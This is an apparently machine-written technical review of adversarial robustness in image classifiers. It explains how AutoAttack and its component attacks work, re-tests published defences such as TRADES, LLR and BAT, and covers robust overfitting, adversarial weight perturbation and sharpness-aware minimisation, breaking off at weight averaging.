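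The number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. When Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with various fixed step sizes, the loss usually levelled off after a few steps, at a value that depended on the step size. The choice of loss function could matter even more. On a network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (2019), PGD gave a robust accuracy of 78.9% with the cross-entropy loss and about 40% with a margin loss.

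### A step size that adjusts itself

The first part of AutoAttack is Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with a step size of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole ε-box, and carries over part of the previous move as momentum. At fixed checkpoints, it either halves the step size or leaves it unchanged. In a 100-iteration run, the checkpoints are at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

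At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it returns to the best point it has found. The long early steps explore the allowed region, and the short later ones refine the best point. Running more steps lengthens both phases, so the user only has to choose the number of steps.

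APGD was only modestly stronger than PGD with a well-chosen fixed step. With the cross-entropy loss, average robust accuracy across 43 networks was 54.8% under the best standard version of PGD and 54.0% under APGD. Changing the loss lowered the average under APGD to 48.5%, and most of that difference came from a few networks on which cross-entropy failed badly.

### Confident networks and vanishing gradients

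Let z_k be the network's raw score for class k, also called a logit, and p_k the resulting probability. For true class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,\big(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

If the network gives the true class a probability close to one, then the probability of every wrong class is close to zero, and so is the gradient. PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so it can still work with a very small gradient. But computers usually store these numbers in 32 bits and round the smallest ones to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD does not change the input.

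Suppose that three classes have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, and that the first class is correct. Shifting one pixel by δ changes the scores by −20δ, +20δ and 0. The true class leads by 1 − 40δ, so the prediction flips at δ = 0.025, which is within the usual limit of 8/255, or 0.031. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves every prediction unchanged, including the point where it flips, but it changes the gradients:

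| Scores multiplied by | Probability of true class | Cross-entropy gradient | Margin-loss gradient | DLR gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 11.6 | 40 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.018 | 400 | 15 |
| 200 | 1 | 0 | 8,000 | 15 |

The exact cross-entropy gradient in the last row is about 10⁻⁸³, too small to represent as a 32-bit number. An evaluation using PGD with cross-entropy would count this image as robust, although the same small shift still makes the network misclassify it. The margin loss is computed from the raw scores, and its gradient remains usable throughout.

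Croce and Hein found this effect in the *Controlling Neural Level Sets* network. Almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero. Dividing its raw scores by a constant, which cannot change any prediction, made PGD much more effective.

The margin loss also changes with the scale of the scores, so in principle an extreme rescaling could defeat it too. Croce and Hein therefore designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

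$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{w - z_y}{s_1 - s_3}$$

Here w is the highest score of any wrong class, and s_1, s_2 and s_3 are the three highest scores overall, in descending order. Adding a constant to every score changes neither difference, and multiplying every score by a constant multiplies both differences by it, so their ratio stays the same. In the example, DLR is −1/2 at every scale. Dividing by the gap between the top two scores would be useless, because the ratio would be −1 for every correctly classified image.

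### FAB, Square Attack and the combined score

AutoAttack runs APGD once with cross-entropy and nine times with a targeted version of DLR, once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, that covers every wrong class. Each run takes 100 steps. The other two attacks already existed and work differently.

FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, instead of the highest loss within ε. It uses the gradients of the raw scores to approximate the decision boundary between two classes as a flat surface. In the example, the true class leads by 1 and the lead shrinks by 40 per unit of δ, so the boundary is 1/40 = 0.025 away. Multiplying the scores by 200 gives the same distance, 200/8,000. AutoAttack also runs FAB against nine target classes.

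Square Attack uses no gradients, so it is useful when a network's gradients are uninformative. It tries up to 5,000 random square-shaped changes to the image and uses only the resulting scores. One defence from 2020, which replaced the usual activation function with a discontinuous one, had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. FAB did not fool it on any additional images, but Square Attack cut its accuracy to 20.4%.

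An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The combined score can be lower than any single attack's because different attacks may succeed on different images.

### The re-tested scores

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers in every case but one. The reduction was more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for 8. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for the methods of 2017 to 2020 at ε = 8/255, except that TRADES used the almost identical 0.031:

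| Method | Clean | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.9 | 56.4 | 55.3 | 53.1 | 53.5 | 59.4 | 53.1 |
| LLR | 86.3 | 52.8 | 55.7 | 52.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 52.8 |
| YOPO | 87.2 | 48.0 | 46.2 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Standard adversarial | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Random-start FGSM | 83.3 | 46.1 | 45.9 | 43.2 | 43.7 | 53.3 | 43.2 |
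| Free | 86.1 | 46.2 | 43.7 | 41.6 | 43.4 | 52.0 | 41.5 |
| CURE, wide network | 83.1 | 41.4 | 41.7 | 38.5 | 39.0 | 47.7 | 38.5 |
| BAT, R-MOSA-LA-4 | 92.8 | 58.6 | 59.1 | 33.6 | 31.2 | 64.2 | 29.4 |
| BAT, R-MC-LA-4 | 92.8 | 66.9 | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 26.9 |

The methods designed for speed held up fairly well. YOPO, random-start FGSM and Free training lost 3 to 5 points, compared with 3 for standard adversarial training. Random-start FGSM scored less than a point below the standard method while using a much smaller network. Free training had slightly outscored PGD training in its own paper, but here it scored 2.6 points below the standard network.

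TRADES and LLR were almost equally robust, and LLR had 1.4 points more clean accuracy. LLR was the only network whose score did not fall under AutoAttack, largely because Qin and colleagues had tested it with a 36,000-step attack, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. Compared with their 20-step figure of 56.4%, LLR's score fell by about 3.6 points, a drop similar to that of TRADES.

In Wang and Zhang's notation for BAT networks, R-MC-LA means a random start, a step towards the most confusing class and adversarial labels. The 4 in the name evidently stands for training at 4/255, because the clean accuracy matches that of their networks trained at that radius. Their paper does not mention R-MOSA. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 32 points below the 59.3% measured under their own strongest attack.

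A successful attack produces an altered image that anyone can check, so further attacks can lower BAT's 26.9% but not raise it. These two networks are clearly less robust at 8/255 than those from standard adversarial training. The result is weaker evidence about BAT networks trained at 8/255, which Croce and Hein did not test. They also tested only one ImageNet network at 4/255, which came from neither LLR nor BAT, so they did not test either method's ImageNet claims.

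### Why BAT lost so much

The small training radius may partly explain BAT's low AutoAttack score, though why PGD made the networks look so robust is a separate question. The networks were trained on perturbations of up to 4/255 and then tested on perturbations twice as large. Their unusually high clean accuracy is consistent with such mild training, but nobody has isolated the effect by testing a network trained with the same radius and ordinary labels.

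On the second question, Croce and Hein provide useful evidence in an appendix, where they ran PGD with different losses and step sizes. Each attack had 100 steps and five restarts:

| Loss | Step size | Standard adversarial | LLR | BAT, R-MC-LA-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.8/255 | 44.9 | 55.5 | 69.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 16/255 | 46.5 | 56.4 | 61.0 |
| Margin | 0.8/255 | 46.0 | 55.1 | 66.5 |
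| Margin | 16/255 | 47.5 | 56.0 | 56.7 |
| DLR | 0.8/255 | 46.5 | 55.7 | 54.8 |
| DLR | 16/255 | 48.1 | 56.5 | 35.2 |

BAT's score varies by more than 34 points across the six attacks, compared with 3.2 for the standard network and 1.4 for LLR. BAT was also much easier to break with the huge step of 16/255. This step moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient to the edge of the box, so the attack jumps from corner to corner instead of following the slope. Croce and Hein compared this to a random search guided by gradients, and suggested that it works best on networks whose loss surface misleads ordinary gradient attacks.

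Square Attack gave a second sign that R-MC-LA-4 masked its gradients, by Wang and Zhang's own criterion. They had argued that BAT did not mask gradients, on the grounds that black-box attacks did less damage than white-box ones. But Square Attack, a black-box attack, cut the network's accuracy to 66.8%, while APGD with cross-entropy, a white-box attack, cut it only to 69.6%.

Vanishing gradients in an overconfident network can't explain BAT's result, because BAT's labels push the network to be less confident. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) proposed a different mechanism in *Imbalanced Gradients*. The margin loss rises when the true class's score falls or the strongest wrong class's score rises. If the gradient from the true class's score is much larger, it determines the attack's direction, even when following the other gradient would have led to an adversarial example.

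Their one-dimensional illustration allows the input to change by between −2 and +2. At the starting point, the true class's score falls steeply to the right, while the wrong class's score rises gently to the left. The margin loss therefore moves the attack right, and it ends at +2 with the prediction still correct. An attack that followed only the wrong class's score would have ended at −2, where the prediction changes.

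Ma and colleagues then attacked BAT's released network with 20-step PGD. An attack that raised only the strongest wrong score fooled the network more often than one that used the full margin loss. On a network with standard adversarial training, using only half of the margin loss weakened the attack, as expected.

This mechanism also fits the order of the three losses in the table. Suppose that a network matches a smoothed label exactly, giving the true class a probability of 0.5 and each of the nine wrong classes 0.056. By the gradient formula, cross-entropy gives a weight of 0.5 to lowering the true score and only 0.056 to raising any one wrong score. The margin loss weights the two equally. Differentiating DLR shows that the weight on lowering the true score, relative to that on raising the strongest wrong one, is

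$$\frac{s_2 - s_3}{s_1 - s_3}$$

which is close to zero when the wrong classes are nearly tied. DLR then concentrates on the wrong classes, which is where Ma and colleagues found BAT to be vulnerable. This is an inference from the formulas, and it assumes that BAT's wrong classes really are nearly tied.

### How far the labels are to blame

Ma and colleagues named label smoothing as a major cause of imbalanced gradients. Other methods that alter labels also lost much of their accuracy under AutoAttack. Feature scattering, a later method from the two researchers behind BAT, fell from 60.6% to 36.6%. Adversarial interpolation, which also trains on adversarial labels, fell from 68.7% to 36.5%. Random-start FGSM is a partial control because it also trains on one attack step but keeps the original labels. It lost only 3 points, so a single attack step is not enough to produce a gap like BAT's.

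Imbalanced gradients may also have causes other than altered labels. Sensible adversarial training stops each training attack once the loss passes a threshold and, as Ma and colleagues describe it, does not alter the labels. It still had imbalanced gradients, and its score fell from 57.2% to 34.2%.

APGD with cross-entropy cut the accuracy of Fu and colleagues' heavily smoothed network to 6.9%, but left BAT at 69.6%. Fu and colleagues concluded that changing the attack's loss helped less against their network than new starting points or larger steps did, whereas against BAT it helped a great deal. Their network had no adversarial training, so smoothing may interact with adversarial training in ways that their experiment could not reveal.

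The amount of smoothing probably matters. Naseer and colleagues cite work by Pang and colleagues in which moderate smoothing improved robustness and excessive smoothing reduced it. BAT can smooth labels heavily, taking up to half of the probability from the true class on CIFAR-10. A clean test would train BAT at 8/255 with original, lightly smoothed and adversarial labels, and run AutoAttack on all three models.

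### What AutoAttack leaves open

Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and its scores are upper estimates of robust accuracy. On the network with the discontinuous activation, Square Attack with 10,000 tries and 10 restarts lowered accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, compared with 18.5% for the full AutoAttack.

Later attacks have found lower robust accuracy for ordinary networks too. Ma and colleagues built an attack that first either raises the highest wrong-class score or lowers the true-class score, alternating between restarts, and then switches to the full margin loss. An ensemble based on it beat AutoAttack on most of the 17 defences they examined. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, automated the choice of attacks. Their algorithm starts with an empty set and repeatedly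 adds the combination of attack and number of steps that fools the most additional images per step. They built the sets using one CIFAR-10 network for each norm, ran them unchanged on 45 leading defences, and found a lower robust accuracy than anyone had before for 29 of them.

AutoAttack also tests only one norm and one radius at a time. A score at 8/255 in the L∞ norm doesn't show how the network would do at 4/255, or against an attacker who may change a few pixels a lot. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues for measuring accuracy over a range of radii, partly because a failed attack can look like robustness at a single radius. A wide range includes radii where the correct result is known. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so if a ten-class network still scores well above 10% on balanced classes, the attack has failed.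 *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes a related benchmark for attacks. It gives each attack the same number of forward and backward passes and compares the size of its successful changes with the smallest that any tested attack has found.

AutoAttack was still the usual test in 2026, but not every paper ran all of it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40 to save computation. This gave robust accuracies about half a percentage point higher than the full test, a difference large enough to reverse the ranking of TRADES and LLR.

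## Robust overfitting and adversarial weight perturbation, from 2020

Robust overfitting is the decline in test robustness late in training, and it makes a network's AutoAttack score depend on when training stopped. Rice, Wong and Kolter found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that keeping the network from the point when test robustness peaked made standard adversarial training as robust as TRADES. Also in 2020, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) raised that peak by training each network at weights shifted in a direction that increases the loss. It improved accuracy under AutoAttack by between half a point and three points and increased training time by about 8%. The usual explanation, that AWP works by making the loss flatter, is only partly convincing.

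### Robust accuracy peaks early

Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry's group. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, dropped after 100 epochs and again after 150. Shortly after the first drop, the network classified 56.8% of test images correctly under ten steps of PGD. By the end of training it managed only 48.6%, even though its accuracy on attacked training images had kept rising. The same thing happened on three other datasets:

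| Dataset | ε | Robust accuracy at the peak | At the end | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |

Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this decline is gradual, and it affects PGD training and TRADES as well as one-step training. It surprised people because in ordinary training, clean accuracy usually keeps improving after a network fits its training images. Researchers were therefore used to training for as long as possible.

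Changing the learning-rate schedule did not help. Smoother schedules gave smoother curves, but robustness still fell after its peak, and the peak was lower. Wider networks were more robust both at the peak and at the end of training, but the gap between the two remained at every width.

The remedy that worked was early stopping. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them throughout training and kept the network that did best on them. With a ResNet-18, the chosen network scored 53.1% on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the best network of the whole run. They also tried the usual remedies for overfitting, each with its best setting:

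| Remedy | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1) | 51.4 | 47.0 |
| Penalty on the squared size of the weights (L2) | 53.6 | 44.8 |
| Cutout (blanking out a patch of each image) | 53.3 | 51.2 |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 59.8 | 52.9 |

Only the extra images clearly improved on early stopping alone, and they still had to be combined with early stopping because robust accuracy fluctuated by several points from epoch to epoch late in that run.

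### How much of the earlier progress was early stopping

The TRADES group had reported a lead of almost ten points over standard adversarial training, but that lead relied on an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the network). When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from a peak of 55.9% to 49.4%. Their best checkpoint of standard adversarial training on a wide residual network scored 57.7% under the same 20-step attack, about a point above the TRADES group's 56.6%. They chose this checkpoint using the test images, which inflated its score, but only by a few tenths of a point, judging by the ResNet-18 experiment.

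Results under AutoAttack are similar. In Croce and Hein's tests, TRADES scored 53.1% and the standard method 44.0%. A later network trained with the standard method, taken from the best checkpoint of its run, scored 52.6%. Most of TRADES's lead therefore came from comparing a network stopped near its peak with one trained past its peak, though differences in training recipe may also have contributed.

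Early stopping has two drawbacks. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) points out that the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy often doesn't have the best clean accuracy. Early stopping also discards the second half of the training run, when the network would have kept improving on attacked training images. AWP was an attempt to use that second half.

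### The loss as a function of the weights

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, studied how the loss changes when the weights change, whereas earlier methods such as LLR dealt with changes to the image. Training ends near a minimum of the loss on the training images. The loss on test images has a slightly different shape, so its minimum lies somewhere else. If the loss is flat around the final weights, this mismatch has little effect, but if the minimum is narrow, a small displacement can raise the loss a lot.

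To see the shape, Wu and colleagues drew a random direction d in the space of weights and rescaled each part of it to match the size of the corresponding weights. They then moved the weights along d by various amounts a and plotted the average loss under attack:

$$g(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta + a\,d,\; x_i + \delta_i,\; y_i)$$

They ran a new PGD attack at every value of a. Two earlier studies had attacked only the original network and reused the altered images on the shifted networks. Such images are weaker against a network they were not made for, so both studies underestimated the loss, and neither found the expected link with robustness.

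When attacks were regenerated for each perturbed set of weights, a sharper loss around the weights was linked to robust overfitting. A ResNet-18 reached its best robust accuracy at epoch 103 of 200. The loss around its weights was flat until then and grew steadily sharper afterwards. By the end, the network correctly classified 84% of attacked training images but only 43% of attacked test images. The pattern held for two other architectures, on SVHN and CIFAR-100, and with other learning-rate schedules.

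Wu and colleagues then found that TRADES, early stopping, MART and RST all gave flatter losses than standard adversarial training, and smaller gaps between training and test robustness. MART, published in 2020, trains on attacked images and adds a penalty like that of TRADES, multiplied by one minus the probability that the network assigns to the true class on the clean image, so the penalty matters most for images that the network gets wrong even without an attack. RST (robust self-training) uses an ordinary classifier to label a large set of unlabelled images, then applies TRADES to these and the original training set together.

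### Training at the worst nearby weights

AWP makes flatness part of the objective by adding an attack on the weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{v} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta + v,\; x_i + \delta_i,\; y_i), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\,\|\theta_l\| \text{ for every layer } l$$

Each image has its own perturbation δ, but all images share the same weight perturbation v. The limit on v_l, the part of v in layer l, is relative to the size of that layer's weights. This is because multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output of a ReLU network unchanged, so a fixed limit would constrain two equivalent networks differently. Wu and colleagues set the relative limit γ to 0.005 or 0.01, or at most 1%.

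In its default form, AWP takes ten attack steps on the images and one on the weights:

```
for each batch (x, y):
    x' = result of 10 PGD steps against the network with weights θ
    g = gradient of the average loss at x' for the weights
    for each layer l:
        v_l = γ · ‖θ_l‖ · g_l / ‖g_l‖
    θ = θ + v                                   (shift the weights)
    g = gradient of the average loss at x' for the weights
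    θ = θ − learning rate · g                   (train)
    θ = θ − v                                   (remove the shift)
```

The last step removes v, which would otherwise push the weights towards higher loss in every batch. The net effect is an ordinary update that uses the gradient from the shifted weights.

A network with one weight shows why this favours flat minima. Suppose its loss has a sharp valley around θ = 2, where it equals 0.10 + 20(θ − 2)², and a flat valley around θ = −2, where it equals 0.15 + 2(θ + 2)². Ordinary training favours the sharp valley because its minimum is lower. With γ = 0.05, AWP can shift the weight by up to 0.1 at either minimum. That raises the loss to 0.30 in the sharp valley but only to 0.17 in the flat one, so the flat valley is better under AWP's objective. If the test loss has the same shape but lies 0.1 further to the right, these are also the test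 losses of the two solutions.

Suppose the weight is at 2.05 and the learning rate is 0.01. The slope there is 2, so an ordinary update moves the weight to 2.03. AWP first shifts the weight by 0.05 × 2.05 = 0.1025 to 2.1525, where the slope is 6.1. Applying that slope to the original weight gives 2.05 − 0.061 = 1.989, on the other side of the minimum. The weight will keep jumping back and forth, because the slope at the shifted point is always at least 4 in size. In the flat valley that slope can be as small as 0.4, so the weight settles ten times closer to the minimum.

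The weight attack needs one more forward and backward pass per batch. With ten-step PGD, that means 12 passes instead of 11, or 9% more, close to the 8% that Wu and colleagues measured. For random-start FGSM, which needs two passes, the extra pass would increase computation by about half. Taking more steps on the weights, or alternating several times between images and weights, made little difference to robustness.

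### What AWP adds

Wu and colleagues added AWP to five methods and trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10. "Pre-training" in the table means starting from a network already trained on additional data. All the robust accuracies come from the best checkpoint of each run, so AWP's gains are in addition to those from early stopping.

| Method | Clean | Clean with AWP | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with AWP | Gain |
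|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 86.07 | 85.57 | 52.60 | 54.04 | 1.44 |
| TRADES | 84.65 | 85.36 | 53.08 | 56.17 | 3.09 |
| MART | 84.17 | 84.43 | 51.10 | 54.23 | 3.13 |
| Pre-training | 87.89 | 88.33 | 54.92 | 57.39 | 2.47 |
| RST | 89.69 | 88.25 | 59.53 | 60.05 | 0.52 |

The improvement from AWP does not look like gradient masking, because for TRADES it added 2.9 points under PGD-20 and slightly more under AutoAttack. By contrast, MART without AWP beat standard adversarial training by 57.9% to 55.8% under 100-step PGD, but was 1.5 points behind it under AutoAttack.

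AWP raised RST's robust accuracy by only half a point and lowered its clean accuracy by 1.4 points. A likely reason for the small gain is that RST's extra images had already removed much of the overfitting that AWP is meant to reduce. If so, AWP is most useful when data are scarce.

The gains look much larger at the end of training. Wu and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs at ε = 8/255, with five runs each, and tested them with PGD-20:

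| Dataset | Best, standard | Best, AWP | Last epoch, standard | Last epoch, AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.36 | 59.12 | 44.49 | 55.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.79 | 55.39 | 44.44 | 54.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.22 | 30.71 | 20.82 | 30.28 |

On CIFAR-10, AWP raised robust accuracy at the last epoch by 10.3 points, but early stopping alone would have recovered 8.4 of them. AWP lowered clean accuracy at the last epoch from 84.6% to 81.1%. On SVHN, it also raised clean accuracy by almost three points.

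Random noise was not an effective substitute for adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). Wu and colleagues trained networks with random weight perturbations, varying their size relative to the weights, γ. Test robustness hardly changed for γ up to 0.3 and began to fall at 0.6, where the noise made even the training images hard to fit. Random noise flattened the loss as much as AWP only at γ = 1, which is 200 times the size of AWP's perturbations.

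### The PAC-Bayes argument

Wu and colleagues justified AWP with a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee from learning theory about networks with random noise u in their weights. Let R be the error rate under attack on new images and R̂ the error rate under attack on the n training images. With probability at least 1 − q over the choice of training images,

$$\mathbb{E}_u[R(\theta+u)] \le \hat R(\theta) + \Big(\mathbb{E}_u[\hat R(\theta+u)] - \hat R(\theta)\Big) + 4\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathrm{KL} + \ln\frac{2n}{q}\Big)}$$

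The term in large brackets is the average rise in training error caused by the noise, and it measures flatness. KL is the divergence between the distribution of noisy weights and a distribution fixed before training. If the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of α times the length of the whole weight vector, and the fixed distribution has the same spread around zero, KL equals 1/(2α²). The last term is then constant, so only the training error and the flatness term can change. An average is never larger than the maximum over the same set, so Wu and colleagues replaced the average rise with the worst-case rise, which AWP reduces.

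The argument for AWP is weak where it replaces the average loss under random weight shifts with the worst case. The paper's experiments showed that random shifts of AWP's size barely change the loss of a network trained without AWP. The flatness term in the bound was therefore already close to zero at that size, and reducing the worst case could not have improved the bound much. If the random shifts are large enough to change the loss noticeably, the worst case within AWP's small region no longer limits the average.

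The constant is also a problem. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if the last term is below 1. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that requires α to be at least about 0.013. A ResNet-18 has roughly 11 million weights, and noise of that size on every one would be about 40 times as long as the weight vector, so no trained network would still classify accurately. The argument may have suggested a useful method, but it does not explain the measured gains. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022) proposed minimising such a bound directly as an alternative to AWP.

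### Sharpness-aware minimisation

The same idea appeared in ordinary training in 2020. Foret and colleagues, in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), introduced SAM, which trains on clean images at the worst weights within a radius ρ of the current ones. Like AWP, it finds those weights with a single gradient step. The two methods fit into a simple scheme:

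| | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Current weights | Ordinary training | Standard adversarial training |
| Worst nearby weights | SAM | AWP |

The theory differs as well. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) note in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* that SAM's guarantee concerns only error on clean images.

SAM was designed to raise clean accuracy, but Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) reported in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* that it also gives some robustness without training on attacked images. Changing a layer's weights can have a similar effect to changing its input. If a layer computes Wx, shifting the weights by V adds Vx to its output, and shifting the input by δ adds Wδ. A network that tolerates changes to its weights may therefore also tolerate some changes to its input.

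Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, extended the experiments. (This is a different group from those behind TRADES and YOPO.) They tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack under an L2 limit, which restricts the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, L2 radius 32/255 |
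|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 31.7 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.4 | 43.6 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 51.8 |
| Standard adversarial, L∞ 8/255 | 84.5 | 79.5 |
| AWP, L∞ 8/255 | 82.0 | 80.1 |
| Standard adversarial, L2 128/255 | 89.2 | 84.8 |
| AWP, L2 128/255 | 89.7 | 86.3 |

SAM raised robust accuracy by up to 20 points without lowering clean accuracy. However, the attack's radius was a quarter of the one used for L2 adversarial training, and the L∞ tests used 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit. At 1/255, the SAM network trained with ρ = 0.4 scored 56.4% under PGD, compared with 81.8% for adversarial training, and its accuracy at 8/255 can only be lower. The size of SAM's benefit is also a little uncertain, because the paper gives AutoAttack scores of both 47.8% and 57.8% for ρ = 0.3.

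Zhang and colleagues suggested SAM as a substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters more. SAM is better compared with very mild adversarial training than with the usual kind. On CIFAR-100, training on perturbations of only 1/255 gave 58.6% robust accuracy, almost twice the 30.1% from SAM with ρ = 0.5, though clean accuracy was 5.7 points lower (72.1% against 77.8%).

Their theoretical model shows a similar gap between SAM and adversarial training. A linear classifier can use one reliable feature, which no small change can reverse, and many weak features, each with an average only η from the decision point. Ordinary training gives the reliable feature some relative weight W. Adversarial training with radius ε multiplies W by η/(η − ε), which doubles it when ε is half of η. SAM multiplies it by about 1 + 2ρ²/3, so even ρ = 0.3 adds only 6%. The model is far simpler than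 a real network, but its results match the experiments, in which SAM has an effect in the same direction as adversarial training but much weaker.

### Is flatness the reason?

Wu and colleagues found that networks with a flatter loss were not always more robust. Of the methods they compared, early stopping had the flattest loss but not the highest test robustness, because its networks resisted attacks on only about 60% of the training images. Raising γ to 0.02 gave the flattest AWP network and the smallest gap between training and test robustness, but it lowered both. A small gap alone doesn't make a network robust, since a network that has learned nothing has no gap either.

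Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured flatness numerically instead of using plots. They calculated how much the loss under attack rises when the weights change, either on average over ten random changes or in the worst case found by PGD on weights and images together. The random changes were up to half the size of each layer's weights, and the worst-case changes were up to 0.075% of that size. Making the limits relative to each layer was essential because rescaling a network's weights can change its measured sharpness without changing its robustness. In one network, such rescaling changed the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, another common measure of sharpness, from 1,990 to values between 505 and 7,936.

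Stutz and colleagues found that, across their CIFAR-10 networks, average-case sharpness had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss on attacked test images. The correlation was only 0.54 for worst-case sharpness, the kind that AWP targets, but they cautioned that this measure is more sensitive to the size of the weight change and so harder to compare across methods. The table gives some of their results for a ResNet-18, with AutoAttack accuracies on 1,000 test images and sharpness measured at the end of training.

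| Training | Final robust accuracy | With early stopping | Average sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 37.2 | 45.4 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| + label smoothing | 38.8 | 46.0 | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| + SiLU (a smooth activation function) | 40.0 | 46.3 | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| + weight averaging | 40.0 | 47.0 | 1.28 | 5.98 |
| + Entropy-SGD (an optimiser that seeks flat minima) | 41.4 | 43.1 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
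| TRADES | 43.3 | 46.6 | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| + AWP | 45.7 | 46.4 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| + AutoAugment (varied automatic image edits) | 46.0 | 46.5 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| + extra unlabelled images | 51.1 | 51.1 | 0.32 | 1.20 |

AWP made the loss flatter by both measures, which the earlier plots had left in doubt. But Entropy-SGD made it flatter still and was over four points less robust than AWP. Label smoothing nearly halved average sharpness and improved robustness by 1.6 points, while SiLU increased average sharpness and improved robustness by 2.8 points.

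Part of the strong correlation comes from measuring robustness by loss instead of accuracy. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, and overfitted networks under attack often have a higher loss because they are confident in wrong predictions. Stutz and colleagues found that lowering the loss towards 2.3 mostly makes wrong predictions less confident and corrects few of them. The loss of a less confident network probably also changes less when its weights are perturbed, which would link flatness to low loss even if flatness did not improve accuracy.

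The early-stopping results support this. Excluding the network with extra data, the final accuracies span almost nine points, but with early stopping they span less than four. Most of the benefit associated with flatness therefore comes from avoiding the late decline. Sharpness is a good sign that a network has begun to overfit, and penalising it can prevent overfitting, but image edits and extra data can also prevent overfitting without targeting sharpness.

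*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), by Wei, Guo and AWP co-author Yisen Wang, offers a later explanation of robust overfitting based on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help to tell a car from a frog, but they also raise the score for "truck". Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on details found only in cars. This helps on training images, which the network can partly memorise, but hurts on new ones.

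To test this, Wei and colleagues measured how much the features behind different classes' scores overlapped. The overlap grew until the most robust checkpoint, at epoch 108 of 200, and then shrank. With knowledge distillation, in which a second network supplies softened labels, the overlap and the robust accuracy both changed little after the peak. Softened labels let a picture of a car count partly as a truck, so the network is penalised less for keeping features the two classes share. This explanation also fits the finding that robust overfitting is milder at ε = 2/255 than at 8/255. Like the evidence on flatness, though, most of this evidence is correlational, and a network could lose shared features and become sharper at the same time.

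Doubts about flatness have also led to changes in AWP. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) argues that AWP lacks a good criterion for how far to shift the weights, proposes one, and reports significantly higher robustness.

### Weight averaging

Weight averaging is a simpler remedy. Training runs as usual, but a second copy of the weights, θ′, keeps a running average and becomes the final network:

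$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

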